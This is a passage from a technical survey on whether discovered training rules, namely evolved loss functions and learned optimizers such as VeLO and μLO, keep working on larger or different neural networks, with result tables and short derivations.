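| VGG-16 | 7.71 | 6.87 | 30.25 | 31.15 |
| AllCNN-C | 7.61 | 6.97 | 28.30 | 28.07 |
| ResNet-18 | 6.58 | 5.28 | 24.74 | 23.26 |
| PreResNet | 6.61 | 6.55 | 29.08 | 28.99 |
| WideResNet | 5.48 | 4.84 | 22.93 | 22.38 |
| SqueezeNet | 8.38 | 7.96 | 31.78 | 31.66 |

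On CIFAR-100, EvoMAL's losses beat cross-entropy on five of the seven networks, sometimes very narrowly. On AlexNet and VGG-16, the losses from all four search methods did worse than cross-entropy, although all of them had beaten it on CIFAR-10. The largest failure was an ML3 loss for ResNet-18, which had beaten cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 but had an error of 60% on CIFAR-100. The network stayed the same in each case, but if it had changed along with the dataset, it would have been easy to blame these failures on the new network.

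### Why 100 classes can stop a loss from working

Morgan and Hougen (2024), in *Evolving Loss Functions for Specific Image Augmentation Techniques*, found more failures of this sort. They ran five searches on CIFAR-10, each with a different kind of image augmentation, and kept three losses per search. Seven of the fifteen, including all three from the search with the lightest augmentation, collapsed when used to train the same type of WideResNet on CIFAR-100.

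The formula for one of the collapsed losses, B0, suggests a reason. If $p$ is the probability that the network gives the correct class, B0 is essentially

$$\mathcal{L}_{B0} = -\sigma\big(\ln(1+e^{p})\big),$$

where σ is the sigmoid function. Its terms for the wrong classes are saturated and contribute almost no gradient. The size of the slope with respect to $p$ stays between 0.11 and 0.125, whatever the value of $p$. The softmax then multiplies this slope by $p(1-p)$ to give the gradient for the correct class's logit. An untrained network gives each class a probability of about 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100, so the initial gradient is about nine times smaller on CIFAR-100. Cross-entropy avoids this because its slope is $-1/p$, which cancels the factor $p$.

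| Loss | Initial gradient size for the correct logit, 10 classes | Same, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| A2 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| B0 | 0.010 | 0.0011 |

A2 was the most reliable of the fifteen losses. It depends on the logarithm of $p$, so its gradient shrinks only a little. The searches trained with Adam, which mostly ignores the scale of the loss, so they would hardly have penalised B0's small gradients, but the WideResNet was trained with SGD. Morgan and Hougen didn't test this explanation, and it may not explain all seven collapses.

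### How well do small networks predict the best loss for large ones?

To save compute, researchers often run the search on a smaller stand-in for the network they care about. This works only if losses that do well on the stand-in also do well on the full-size network. Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two rankings:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

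Identical rankings have τ = 1, and unrelated ones have τ near 0.

In *Neural Loss Function Evolution for Large-Scale Image Classifier Convolutional Neural Networks*, Morgan and Hougen (2024) ran preliminary searches with two very small networks. They then trained EfficientNetV2-Small, an image classifier with about 20 million parameters, using the best 30 losses from each search. The table also includes shortened training runs of the large network and the stand-in from the five augmentation searches.

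| Stand-in | Full-size network | Losses compared | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer convolutional network, 14,000 parameters | EfficientNetV2-Small | 30 | 0.18 |
| Nine-layer ResNet, 30,000 parameters | EfficientNetV2-Small | 30 | 0.18 |
| EfficientNetV2-Small, short run, 32-pixel images | EfficientNetV2-Small | 30 | 0.03 |
| EfficientNetV2-Small, short run, 96-pixel images | EfficientNetV2-Small | 30 | 0.51 |
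| ResNet, 6.5 million parameters | WideResNet, 36 million parameters | 24 per search | 0.03 to 0.31 |

At τ = 0.18, the stand-in orders 59% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance. For random rankings of 30 losses, τ would have a standard deviation of about 0.13, so 0.18 is weak evidence of any agreement. The τ of 0.51 corresponds to 75% of pairs, but it was the highest from 18 set-ups that Morgan and Hougen tried, so it is probably somewhat too high.

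Network size can't fully explain the poor agreement, because the short runs with 32-pixel images used the same architecture as the full runs and still had a τ of only 0.03. Augmentation also affects the rankings. When Morgan and Hougen evaluated 1,000 random losses on the same network and images with different augmentations, the rankings under the lightest augmentation agreed fairly well with the others, with τ between 0.71 and 0.77. Among the best 50 losses, τ dropped to between 0.04 and 0.21.

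A stand-in can thus be useful for rejecting losses that barely work but still be poor at choosing between good ones, partly because accuracy varies from run to run. On the 14,000-parameter network, the winning loss beat cross-entropy by an average of 0.37 percentage points, but its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.57 points across repeated runs. A search that scores each loss with a single run will often pick a loss that scored well by chance.

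### Evolved losses on full-size networks

That winner, Bessel Loss, did worse than cross-entropy on EfficientNetV2-Small. Its accuracy was 94.51%, compared with 95.83% for cross-entropy, so its earlier lead of 0.37 points became a deficit of 1.32. The training length, image size and augmentation changed along with the network, and any of them may have contributed.

Morgan and Hougen then searched again with short runs of EfficientNetV2-Small. They tested the best 150 losses in successively longer training runs and kept three. NeuroLoss1, the most successful of the three on CIFAR-10, also beat cross-entropy on three networks that the search had not used. The table gives accuracy in percent.

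| Network | Cross-entropy | NeuroLoss1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-Small (used in the search) | 95.83 | 95.95 | +0.13 |
| WideResNet | 95.67 | 95.86 | +0.19 |
| SE-ResNeXt | 95.22 | 95.83 | +0.61 |
| DavidNet | 93.76 | 94.04 | +0.28 |

NeuroLoss1 shows no transfer gap here, since its lead was larger on every new network than on the old one. The images stayed the same, but the new networks were trained with SGD instead of Adam and with a different augmentation, so the loss evidently still worked when the network, optimizer and augmentation all changed together.

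NeuroLoss1's largest gain, on SE-ResNeXt, may partly reflect how that network was trained. Morgan and Hougen used the same schedule as for WideResNet, which they had adapted from earlier work on WideResNet. If this schedule suits SE-ResNeXt less well, NeuroLoss1 may have partly compensated for it. The gain also did not carry over to CIFAR-100, where SE-ResNeXt was the only one of the four networks on which cross-entropy beat all three evolved losses.

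A2 also kept much of its advantage. It was selected partly using WideResNet, so the better test is on EfficientNetV2-Small, which Morgan and Hougen fine-tuned on photographs of cars, flowers and assorted objects. With label smoothing, A2 came first on the cars under every augmentation. On the other two datasets, sometimes A2 came first and sometimes smoothed cross-entropy did. Three other evolved losses did poorly on the cars, but the data had changed as well as the network, so the change of network may not be the cause.

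### A smaller advantage doesn't always mean poor transfer

Some networks have little room for improvement from a new loss. *Optimizing Loss Functions Through Multivariate Taylor Polynomial Parameterization* (Gonzalez and Miikkulainen, 2020) presents TaylorGLO, which represents a loss as a polynomial with eight adjustable numbers and evolves those numbers. The paper doesn't report training another network with a finished loss. TaylorGLO's gains on CIFAR-10 ranged from about three percentage points on AllCNN-C to none on one of the wide ResNets. If a loss found with AllCNN-C gained nothing on that wide ResNet, it might still have transferred as well as any loss could.

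The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen report 89.65% accuracy for AllCNN-C with cross-entropy and 92.71% with TaylorGLO. Raymond and colleagues, who tuned their baselines heavily, reached 92.39% with cross-entropy on the same architecture, and TaylorGLO added only 0.26 points. The two training set-ups may differ in other ways, but a weak baseline probably explains much of the original gain. An untuned baseline on either the original or the new network could create an apparent transfer gap or hide a real one.

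Baikal, an earlier loss from the same line of work, came from a search on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In *Improved Training Speed, Accuracy, and Data Utilization Through Loss Function Optimization* (2019), it beat cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 at every training length tested, especially the short ones. A loss that raises the effective learning rate could also produce this pattern.

Meng and Pei (2026), in *Distribution-Free Pretraining of Classification Losses via Evolutionary Dynamics*, avoid fitting a loss to a particular network by leaving networks out of the search. They generate random predictions with random labels and evolve a small neural loss that should assign a higher value whenever the correct class has a lower probability. For two predictions whose losses differ by $\Delta L$, the search minimises

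$$\ln\big(1+e^{-s\,\Delta L}\big),$$

where $s$ is +1 or −1, depending on which prediction is worse. They then used the finished loss to train ResNets of three depths on CIFAR-10, with the same optimizer and schedule each time.

| Loss | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 87.6 | 91.3 | 92.5 |
| Evolved loss | 91.1 | 93.4 | 93.9 |
| Same kind of loss, trained by gradient descent | 90.6 | 91.9 | 92.3 |
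| L2T-DLN, which adjusts its loss during training | 90.7 | 93.4 | 93.8 |

The evolved loss's lead shrank from 3.5 to 1.4 points as the networks got deeper. L2T-DLN's lead shrank almost identically, from 3.1 to 1.3 points, even though it can adapt its loss to each network as it trains. The shrinking leads are therefore probably due to deeper networks having less to gain rather than to a transfer gap. By contrast, the version trained by gradient descent went from a lead of 3.0 points on ResNet-8 to a deficit of 0.2 on ResNet-32, even though it ranked the artificial predictions very well.

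The step-size problem remains even when the search uses no networks. Once a pair is in the right order, multiplying the loss by ten lowers the search's score. For a difference of 0.5, the score falls from 0.47 to 0.007. The search therefore favors steeper losses, and under SGD a steeper loss acts like a higher learning rate. Meng and Pei started every run at a learning rate of 0.01. Tuning the rate separately for cross-entropy at each depth would show how much of the lead comes from the shape of the evolved loss.

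## Do learned optimizers work on larger and different networks?

Learned optimizers replace SGD or Adam. Researchers have tested them on new networks more carefully than any other kind of discovered rule, often changing only one property of the network at a time. Most can train networks several times larger than the ones used in their search, in some cases as well as a tuned Adam. They tend to do badly on much larger networks and in much longer runs, and the earliest ones failed even when only the activation function changed.

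### From gradient history to weight change

Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, introduced a design that many later learned optimizers build on. Their optimizer is an LSTM with two layers of 20 units, and it handles each weight of the inner learner separately. For a weight θ with gradient $g_t$ at step $t$, it computes

$$(u_t,\ h_{t+1}) = m_\phi(g_t,\ h_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + u_t.$$

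Here $h_t$ is the LSTM's memory of this weight's earlier gradients and $u_t$ is the change to the weight. Every weight has its own memory, but all weights share the LSTM's parameters φ. The search adjusts φ by gradient descent to minimise the sum of the inner learner's losses over a run.

The memory lets the optimizer use past gradients, which SGD does not use. Suppose one weight's last five gradients were all 0.1, while another's alternated between 0.1 and −0.1 and ended at 0.1. SGD would change both weights by the same amount. The LSTM can learn to take a large step for the first weight, whose gradients agree, and a small one for the second, which seems to be jumping back and forth across its best value.

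Many later designs give the optimizer running averages like Adam's, so it doesn't have to learn to compute them. Some also separate the size of a step from its direction. The optimizer that Metz and colleagues introduced in 2020 outputs two numbers for each weight, $a$ and $b$, and changes the weight by $e^a b$. Lowering $a$ by 10 makes the step about 22,000 times smaller, so even a small network can produce a wide range of step sizes.

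### Early optimizers failed on a new activation function

In one experiment, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained an optimizer on a network with a single hidden layer of 20 sigmoid units, which squash signals to between 0 and 1. The network learned to classify MNIST digits in runs of 100 steps. They then froze the optimizer and tested it on different networks. It still beat Adam and three other hand-designed methods, whose learning rates they had tuned for each problem, when the network had 40 units instead of 20 or two hidden layers instead of one. It no longer worked when the network had ReLU units instead of sigmoid ones.

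Only the activation function changed, so it must have caused the failure. Andrychowicz and colleagues say that ReLU makes the course of training too different. Larger gradients may be the reason. A sigmoid's slope is at most 0.25, so it shrinks the gradient at least fourfold on the way back to the first layer, while a ReLU unit either passes the gradient on unchanged or blocks it. An optimizer that had only received shrunken gradients might then take steps that are far too large, though this explanation is untested.

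Wichrowska, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017), in *Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize*, repeated the test with an optimizer of the same design. It failed on a ReLU version of the network used in the search and on a small convolutional network, even though the images were the same. Since the convolutional network also used ReLU units, its failure doesn't show that convolutions were a problem. A result from Andrychowicz and colleagues suggests that they can be. When they searched with a network that had both convolutional and dense layers, a single LSTM for all weights wasn't good enough, so they used a separate one for each type of layer.

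An optimizer that processes one weight at a time also has no information about the rest of the network. Wichrowska and colleagues therefore added two levels to their design. A small recurrent network handles each weight, a larger one coordinates the weights within each layer, and a third coordinates the layers. They also made it harder for the optimizer to memorise a step size by starting every run in the search with a random learning rate between 0.000001 and 0.01. The optimizer could not read this rate directly and could only raise or lower it in response to the gradients.

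The problems in this search included simple two-dimensional functions, quadratic bowls and problems with noisy or very sparse gradients, but no neural networks. The optimizer nevertheless trained small dense and convolutional networks about as well as Adam. It also trained two large image classifiers, Inception V3 and ResNet V2, about as well as tuned hand-designed methods for the first 10,000 to 20,000 steps. After that it stopped making progress, and the loss on Inception V3 settled at about 6.5. If that figure is plain cross-entropy, the network ended up hardly better than chance, since guessing at random among ImageNet's 1,000 classes gives 6.9.

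The optimizer may have stalled because these runs were longer than those in the search, rather than because the networks were larger. Search runs averaged about 13,000 steps according to Wichrowska and colleagues' distributions, so the optimizer stalled at roughly the point where many of them had ended. A long run on a small network would have helped to separate the effects of run length and network size.

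### An unsupervised rule on 11 layers and 10,000 units

The unsupervised rule that Metz and colleagues found in 2018 handled a new activation function much better. It is meant to produce useful features without labels, so the search scored it by fitting a linear model to the features of a few labelled images and testing that model on others. The search used networks with at most five layers of 512 units, but the frozen rule also worked on networks with 11 layers and on networks with 10,000 units per layer, and the wider networks used their extra capacity.

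All networks in the search used ReLU units. Replacing them with leaky ReLU or Swish, two similar functions that let some negative signals through, hardly reduced accuracy. Even with units that output only two values, the trained networks were twice as accurate as untrained ones. Gradient descent can't train these units in the usual way, because their slope is zero almost everywhere, but this rule doesn't use the network's gradients.

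Sampling networks of many sizes probably helped, as did using batch normalisation in every layer. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's input to a standard range, which prevents the growth with width that can make a fixed step size too large for a wide layer. However, Metz and colleagues compared the rule's results on the new activation functions with untrained networks, a much weaker baseline than a tuned hand-designed method. These results show that the rule works on these networks, but they don't measure its transfer gap.

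The rule was less robust to a change in the type of data. After 30 hours of searching on images, it produced features that classified film reviews almost 10% better than those of an untrained network. After 200 hours this benefit had disappeared, although the rule was still improving on new image datasets.

### Changing width and batch size one at a time

In 2020, Metz and colleagues ran more systematic tests of the optimizer whose search had covered about 6,000 small problems. They started from two dense networks, one with two layers of 32 units for MNIST and one with two layers of 64 units for CIFAR-10, both using batches of 128 images. They varied the number of units, the batch size and the number of training images one at a time, going beyond the ranges the search had covered.

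At each setting they also trained the network with Adam at eight learning rates, from about 0.000003 to 0.01. This is a demanding comparison for the learned optimizer, because Adam could use a new learning rate for every width while the learned optimizer received no tuning.

On MNIST, the learned optimizer matched the best Adam run even at widths and batch sizes outside the range of the search. On CIFAR-10, it worked somewhat beyond that range but diverged further out. The effect of changing the width can therefore depend on the dataset, and a sweep on MNIST alone would have overstated how well the optimizer generalizes. The optimizer was also more sensitive to the amount of data, and its performance fell quickly as the training set shrank. The scores are test losses averaged over 10,000 steps, so they reflect the speed of early progress as well as the quality of the final network.

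Metz and colleagues also tried two residual networks, which have shortcuts that let signals skip layers. On a 14-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the learned optimizer did about as well as Adam and SGD with momentum. On a 35-layer network trained on ImageNet, it did slightly worse. They had tuned only the learning rates of the hand-designed optimizers, and they note that better schedules would have improved them.

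The most unusual inner learner in these tests was another learned optimizer. Metz and colleagues used their finished optimizer to run a new search from scratch, and for 10,000 steps it did about as well as Adam with a tuned learning rate. After that, the new search got worse. The original set of problems included nothing like a search for an optimizer, so this is a larger change of learner than any increase in width.

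### Poor transfer between a dense and a convolutional network

Metz and colleagues (2022) searched much more narrowly. For each of several optimizer designs, they searched with either a dense network on Fashion-MNIST or a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, then tested the resulting optimizer on the other task. Transfer was generally poor in both directions, but the network and dataset changed together, so the results don't isolate the effect of architecture.

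The optimizer's design mattered less than the details of the search. Metz and colleagues compared two searches that differed only in their random seed. The optimizer eventually overfitted in both, but its performance varied a lot along the way. One design can therefore look better than another because its search happened to stop at a good moment. Repeating the search would reveal this, but most studies lack the resources to do so.

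When tuned on the dense network, NAdamW also overfitted on two tasks that used other dense networks, one to classify ImageNet images and one to compress and reconstruct CIFAR-10 images. Surprisingly, it kept improving on the convolutional network and on a recurrent language model, so the tuned settings transferred better to different network families than to the same one. The data and sometimes the loss changed too, and evidently the network family alone doesn't predict whether transfer will succeed.

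The time a learned optimizer adds to each training step can also change with the network. Steps with the 197-parameter optimizer took 13% longer than steps with SGD for an 18-layer residual network with batches of 128 images, and 139% longer for a Transformer with batches of two text sequences. A learned optimizer may therefore need fewer steps than SGD on a new network but still take more time.

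### VeLO's search covered many kinds of network

The largest attempt to avoid these failures is VeLO, an optimizer that Google researchers designed to work on new networks without any tuning. In *VeLO*, an LSTM with 512 units runs once for each weight matrix in the inner learner. It reads summary statistics of the weights and gradients, the training loss, and the fraction of training completed. It outputs the parameters of a tiny network, with two hidden layers of four units each, that computes the change for every weight in the matrix. Each layer thus gets its own update rule, which can change during training. The LSTMs for different layers also exchange information.

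The search sampled dense, convolutional, residual and recurrent networks, Transformers for text and images, autoencoders and other learned optimizers. It varied their width, depth and activation function, and randomly changed the training process, for example by lowering the numerical precision. Some of these networks took over a thousand times as long to train as others, so the search sampled the fast ones more often. It used between 1,000 and 4,000 of Google's TPU chips for about four weeks, or roughly 4,000 TPU-months.

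*VeLO* tested its learned optimizer on 83 small tasks, with one untuned run each. VeLO beat 15 hand-designed optimizers with tuned learning rates on every task. On about half the tasks, Adam with a tuned learning rate would have needed more than four times as many steps to reach the same loss. VeLO also beat the best of 1,000 NAdamW settings on more than 85% of the tasks. However, these tasks resemble the ones in the search, so most of the networks were well inside the range the search had sampled.

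VeLO also did well on some network families that its search had not included, such as the MLP-Mixer, an image classifier built from dense layers, and a type of network that represents three-dimensional scenes. On both, it beat hand-designed optimizers with tuned learning rates and roughly matched the heavily tuned NAdamW. A wide search can therefore produce an optimizer that handles new architectures at moderate sizes.

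### VeLO falls behind above 500 million parameters

VeLO did worse relative to Adam as networks grew. The VeLO team trained vision Transformers of several sizes on the same 900 million images, using either VeLO or an Adam set-up that specialists had refined for more than a year. VeLO matched or beat Adam on the base-size models, began to fall behind on the 300-million-parameter model, and was clearly worse on the 650-million-parameter one. Because the data and general architecture stayed the same, little besides size changed, which suggests that size itself was a problem.

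With language models, VeLO had trouble at a smaller size. Many runs with 100 million parameters diverged because the signals inside the network grew without limit, as one would expect if the steps were too large for wide layers. A small amount of weight decay fixed this. VeLO then beat Adafactor, a hand-designed optimizer with a tuned learning rate, at small batch sizes but did worse at very large ones. Users might have to tune the weight decay, though, and VeLO was designed to avoid tuning.

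On a language model with 8 billion parameters, VeLO was unstable even with weight decay. After the same number of steps, it had made less progress than untuned Adafactor, even though its batches were four times as large. This was a single run. The search had included only a few networks with even 25 million parameters, and this model was 320 times that size.

Long runs were a separate problem for VeLO. The search mostly used runs of up to 20,000 steps and finished with some of up to 200,000. VeLO's advantage shrank as runs approached 200,000 steps. On a network that predicts the energy of crystals, 46,000 steps with VeLO gave a better result than 184,000 steps with a tuned hand-designed optimizer. But when the researchers planned a run of 200,000 steps or more on the same network, VeLO gave a worse result than in shorter runs, so network size can't explain the decline.

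VeLO also depends on the starting weights, since every run in its search began with random ones. When VeLO took over a network that another optimizer had partly trained, the loss jumped immediately. Extending VeLO's own finished runs was also difficult. In a test on 620 tasks, simply continuing past the planned number of steps was the worst of the methods compared in 52% of cases. Anyone using VeLO to fine-tune an existing model would face this dependence on starting weights even if the architecture were familiar.

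Reinforcement learning differed more from the tasks used in the search. With VeLO and PPO, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk but earned much less reward than with Adam at its default settings. With VeLO and evolution strategies, the robot only learned to stand still. Both networks were small and dense, so the unfamiliar kind of training is a more likely cause of these poor results than the architecture.

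### An independent test of VeLO on four benchmark tasks

Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimizers on tasks from the MLCommons benchmark. They used default settings for the hand-designed optimizers, which should have favoured VeLO. For each task, the table gives VeLO's loss and the best hand-designed optimizer's loss after a fixed number of steps.

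| Task and network | Training loss, best hand-designed | Training loss, VeLO | Validation loss, best hand-designed | Validation loss, VeLO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteo, advert clicks, recommendation network | 0.1220 | 0.1229 | 0.1237 | 0.1240 |
| FastMRI, medical scans, U-Net | 0.2692 | 0.2804 | 0.2850 | 0.2851 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.0470 | 0.1046 | 1.6345 | 1.5017 |
| OGBG, molecules, graph network | 0.0165 | 0.0153 | 0.0462 | 0.0522 |

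VeLO had the lowest training loss on one of the four tasks and the lowest validation loss on another. Comparing it with the best of five competitors on each task puts it at a disadvantage, but Adam alone had a lower training loss than VeLO on three tasks and a lower validation loss on three. Some of these differences are tiny.

Rezk and colleagues also measured speed. They set a target for each task and compared the time each optimizer took to reach it with the fastest time. The benchmark turns these ratios into a score, which is 1 if an optimizer is fastest on every task. On the training targets, Adam scored 1.00 and VeLO 0.19. On the validation targets, VeLO scored 0.71, NAdamW 0.49 and Adam 0.24. Several of the networks overfitted, so an optimizer that fit the training data less well could get a better validation result. Rezk and colleagues suspect that this, rather than good optimization,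 explains most of the reversal.

They also dispute that VeLO needs no tuning, because users must enter the planned number of steps. VeLO reached the training target for OGBG but not for Criteo when the researchers entered the number that fit within the time limit, and the reverse happened when they entered 75% of that number. A user would have to try both values to get the best result on each task.

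Training length is a more likely explanation for VeLO's poor result on ResNet-50 than an unfamiliar architecture. The ResNet-50 run lasted 150,000 steps, the longest of the four, and was close to the point where the VeLO team had found that the optimizer's advantage disappears. Unfamiliarity doesn't fit the pattern of results, because VeLO's search had included residual networks but no graph networks, yet its training loss was more than twice the best one on ResNet-50 and the lowest of all on the graph network.

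The two evaluations also disagree about OGBG. In *VeLO*, it was the only one of six MLCommons tasks on which the learned optimizer did worse than Adam, which had been tuned over 20 settings. In the other evaluation, which used untuned baselines, VeLO reached the lowest training loss. Tuning may well explain the different rankings, though the set-ups differed in other ways too. In time-limited runs on ImageNet, VeLO reached a validation accuracy of 72.9%, compared with 71.4% for the best untuned baseline and 77.5% for a baseline with tuned settings.

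### From a small dense network to ResNet50 and Transformers

When many machines train one network together, exchanging gradients after every step takes a lot of time. In local SGD, each machine takes several steps before the machines average their changes. *Meta-learning Optimizers for Communication-Efficient Learning* (Joseph, Thérien and colleagues, 2023) replaced the averaging with a learned optimizer, in simulations of eight machines that each took four steps per round. One version, LOpt-A, computes an update from the average change, and another, LAgg-A, also uses each machine's individual change.

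The search used a dense network with three hidden layers and about half a million parameters, classifying 32-by-32-pixel ImageNet images. The frozen optimizer then trained networks 10 to 50 times larger. The table gives the number of rounds local SGD took to reach its lowest loss, divided by the number each method took to reach that same loss. Adam made one update per round, using the same amount of data.

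| Network and data | Adam | LOpt-A | LOpt-A's speed relative to Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network, ImageNet at 32 pixels (used in the search) | 2.00 | 4.26 | 2.1 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet at 64 pixels | 2.10 | 2.56 | 1.2 |
| Vision Transformer, ImageNet at 64 pixels | 2.18 | 2.31 | 1.1 |
| Transformer language model, text | 3.56 | 6.76 | 1.9 |

LOpt-A was faster than Adam on every network, but most of its advantage disappeared on ResNet50 and the vision Transformer. It kept nearly all of its advantage on the language model, although both the architecture and the type of data had changed. LAgg-A also transferred, but it was slower than Adam on the vision Transformer and became unstable late in training on ResNet50. The leads over Adam are hard to interpret because the description of the tuning leaves unclear whether Adam's settings suited the larger networks. The runs were also short.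 After 1,000 rounds, the image classifiers had seen each picture only about three times and were far from fully trained.

A smaller experiment separated the effects of architecture and data. Joseph and colleagues searched for optimizers using a dense network with two hidden layers on Fashion-MNIST. The resulting optimizers worked well on a deeper dense network and on a convolutional network with the same images. But one of them, LAgg-A, had trouble when the network supposedly stayed the same and the images came from CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. It did well again with a convolutional network on these two datasets, where both the architecture and the images had changed.

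Joseph and colleagues suspect that the dense network had changed after all. Fashion-MNIST pictures have 784 grey pixels, while CIFAR-10's colour pictures have 3,072 values, so the first layer needs about four times as many weights. As in wide layers, this could matter because the effects of many small weight changes add up. If each weight changes by 0.001, as in the earlier example, a first-layer unit's total input shifts by up to 0.78 on Fashion-MNIST and 3.07 on CIFAR-10. A three-by-three convolutional filter has only 9 inputs for a grey picture and 27 for a colour one, so its total input shifts by at most 0.027. This would explain why the convolutional network was easier to train, and a similar effect may have contributed to the divergence on CIFAR-10 in the 2020 sweeps. Converting the colour pictures to grey ones of the original size could test this explanation.

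More variety in the search helped. LAgg-A did better on ImageNet with the dense network when the search also included CIFAR-10. In another search, Joseph and colleagues used dense networks of four widths, from 64 to 512 units. The resulting optimizer trained a 152-layer ResNet to 40% accuracy on ImageNet in 2,000 rounds, beating tuned local SGD with momentum.

### OPEN: an optimizer for reinforcement-learning agents

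VeLO did poorly with PPO, but a learned optimizer might do better if the search for it uses reinforcement learning tasks. Goldie, Lu and colleagues (2024) developed such an optimizer, called OPEN, in *Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?*. It replaces Adam, while PPO still provides the loss. Besides gradients and their running averages, OPEN takes as input how far training has progressed, each layer's position in the network, and how active each unit is compared with the rest of its layer. It can also add random noise to the policy's weights, which helps the agent explore and can revive inactive units.

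Several of these inputs are relative. A layer halfway through the network has the same position value whether there are four layers or forty, and a unit with average activity has the value 1 at any width. On a new network, these inputs should therefore be closer to the ones OPEN was trained on than raw layer numbers and signal sizes would be, although Goldie and colleagues did not isolate this effect.

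The learned optimizer OPEN was trained on a range of grid worlds, always using agents with a hidden size of 16. It was then tested on smaller and larger agents, both in the original range and in six other kinds of grid world, with 64 random seeds for each combination. OPEN beat Adam at every agent size in all six new kinds, and in most of them its lead was larger at some new sizes than at 16. The tests in the original grid worlds changed only the agent's size, which is rare for such tests in reinforcement learning, and OPEN did better than Adam there too.

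OPEN's growing lead may reflect Adam's settings rather than better performance by OPEN on the new sizes. Goldie and colleagues tuned Adam for agents of size 16 and kept those settings for the others. If a larger agent needed a lower learning rate, Adam would have fallen behind even if OPEN had gained nothing. In the 2020 sweeps, by contrast, Adam had a new learning rate at every width, and the learned optimizer only matched it.

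How OPEN compares with Adam can depend heavily on how Adam's settings are chosen. On Craftax-Classic, a survival game with very different rules from the grid worlds, OPEN did much better than Adam with the grid-world settings, but slightly worse than Adam tuned on Craftax-Classic itself.

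## What makes a discovered rule transfer better?

Many discovered rules fail on a new network because their updates are the wrong size for it. The best-supported remedies scale or normalise each update with a hand-written formula. Researchers have also varied the inner learners during the search and limited how much of the algorithm the search can change. Most of the evidence comes from learned optimizers, so it is less clear what would help a learned loss or a reinforcement-learning update rule.

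### Scaling updates to the width of a layer

A learned optimizer that changes every weight by 0.001 can shift a unit's input by 0.128 in a layer of width 128 and by 8.192 in a layer of width 8,192. Maximal update parametrization, or μP, prevents this growth by scaling a network's starting weights, outputs and updates according to its width. Researchers first used it with SGD and Adam to tune a learning rate on a narrow network and reuse it on a wide one.

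The table gives the rules for optimizers like Adam, whose steps hardly depend on the size of the gradients. A layer's fan-in is the number of inputs each of its units receives.

| Layer | Variance of starting weights | Factor on the layer's output | Factor on each update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1/fan-in | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden | 1/fan-in | 1 | 1/fan-in |
| Output | 1 | 1/fan-in | 1 |

In a hidden layer of width $n$, the fan-in is $n$. With signals of +1 or −1 and matching changes, as in the earlier example, a proposed change of size $u$ for every weight now shifts the unit's input by

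$$\Delta h = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{u}{n} = u,$$

whatever the width. With $u$ = 0.128, each weight changes by 0.001 at width 128 and by about 0.000016 at width 8,192, and the shift is 0.128 in both cases.

The factor on the output layer works the same way. If every weight there changes by 0.001, the weighted sum shifts by up to 0.001$n$, and dividing by $n$ brings this back to 0.001. The input layer needs no correction for width because its fan-in is the number of values in each input. So μP also doesn't correct for larger images, which may have caused the trouble Joseph and colleagues had with colour pictures.

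Thérien and colleagues proved that these rules work for two designs of learned optimizer, the small one by Metz and colleagues and the larger one behind VeLO. The proof assumes that updates align with the layer's inputs, as in the example. They call an optimizer a μLO if the networks used in its search were scaled this way.

### μLO on wider, deeper and longer-trained networks

The search for μLO used only dense networks, with widths of 128, 512 and 1,024. These networks learned to classify small ImageNet pictures in runs of 1,000 steps. The search took about 100 GPU-hours. For each design, Thérien and colleagues also ran a control search with the same tasks and amount of compute, but with standard scaling instead of μP. The difference between μLO and its control therefore shows the effect of μP.

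On the images used in the search, the control for the small design diverged on networks wider than 2,048 units, while μLO's results kept improving up to 8,192. When the images were 64 by 64 pixels instead of 32 by 32, this control diverged even at width 512, which the search had included. μLO still trained these networks smoothly, even though μP doesn't correct for image size.

Thérien and colleagues then ranked six optimizers on five tasks, three with dense networks and two with Transformers. The table gives average ranks by training loss after 5,000 steps, where 1 is best. "VeLO's design" means an optimizer with the same architecture as the published VeLO, but found by a much smaller search.

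| Optimizer | Width 2,048 | Largest width for each task |
|---|---|---|
| μLO, small design | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| μLO, VeLO's design | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Adam with μP | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| AdamW | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Control, small design | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Control, VeLO's design | 6.0 | 5.8 |

The gap between μLO and the controls is strong evidence for μP. μLO's lead over AdamW is harder to interpret. Thérien and colleagues tried more than 500 settings for each hand-designed optimizer on each task, but only at width 1,024. They lacked the compute to retune AdamW at every width, and its rank fell as the networks grew, as one would expect if its learning rate had become too high. Adam with μP is a fairer comparison because its settings should carry over to wider networks. μLO still ranked higher, though ranks don't measure the size of the difference.

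μP also helped where its theory makes no promise. When the researchers increased the depth from 3 layers to 16 at width 1,024, μLO stayed stable on dense networks and Transformers. One control diverged immediately on the deep dense network, and the other diverged on the Transformers. In runs of 25,000 steps, 25 times as long as those in the search, μLO steadily reduced the loss, while the controls stalled, became unstable or diverged. Thérien and colleagues suspect that μP helps in both cases by keeping the signals inside the network stable.

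In *PyLO* (2026), Janson, Thérien and colleagues used the small μLO to train a standard vision Transformer on ImageNet for 150,000 steps, but training diverged after 65,000. The best accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 77.2% for Adam. The Transformer's width of 768 is well inside the range used in the search, so excessive width can't explain the failure. Janson and colleagues blame the short runs in the search. When they added a hand-designed schedule that gradually lowered the step size, training remained stable to the end and accuracy reached 71%.

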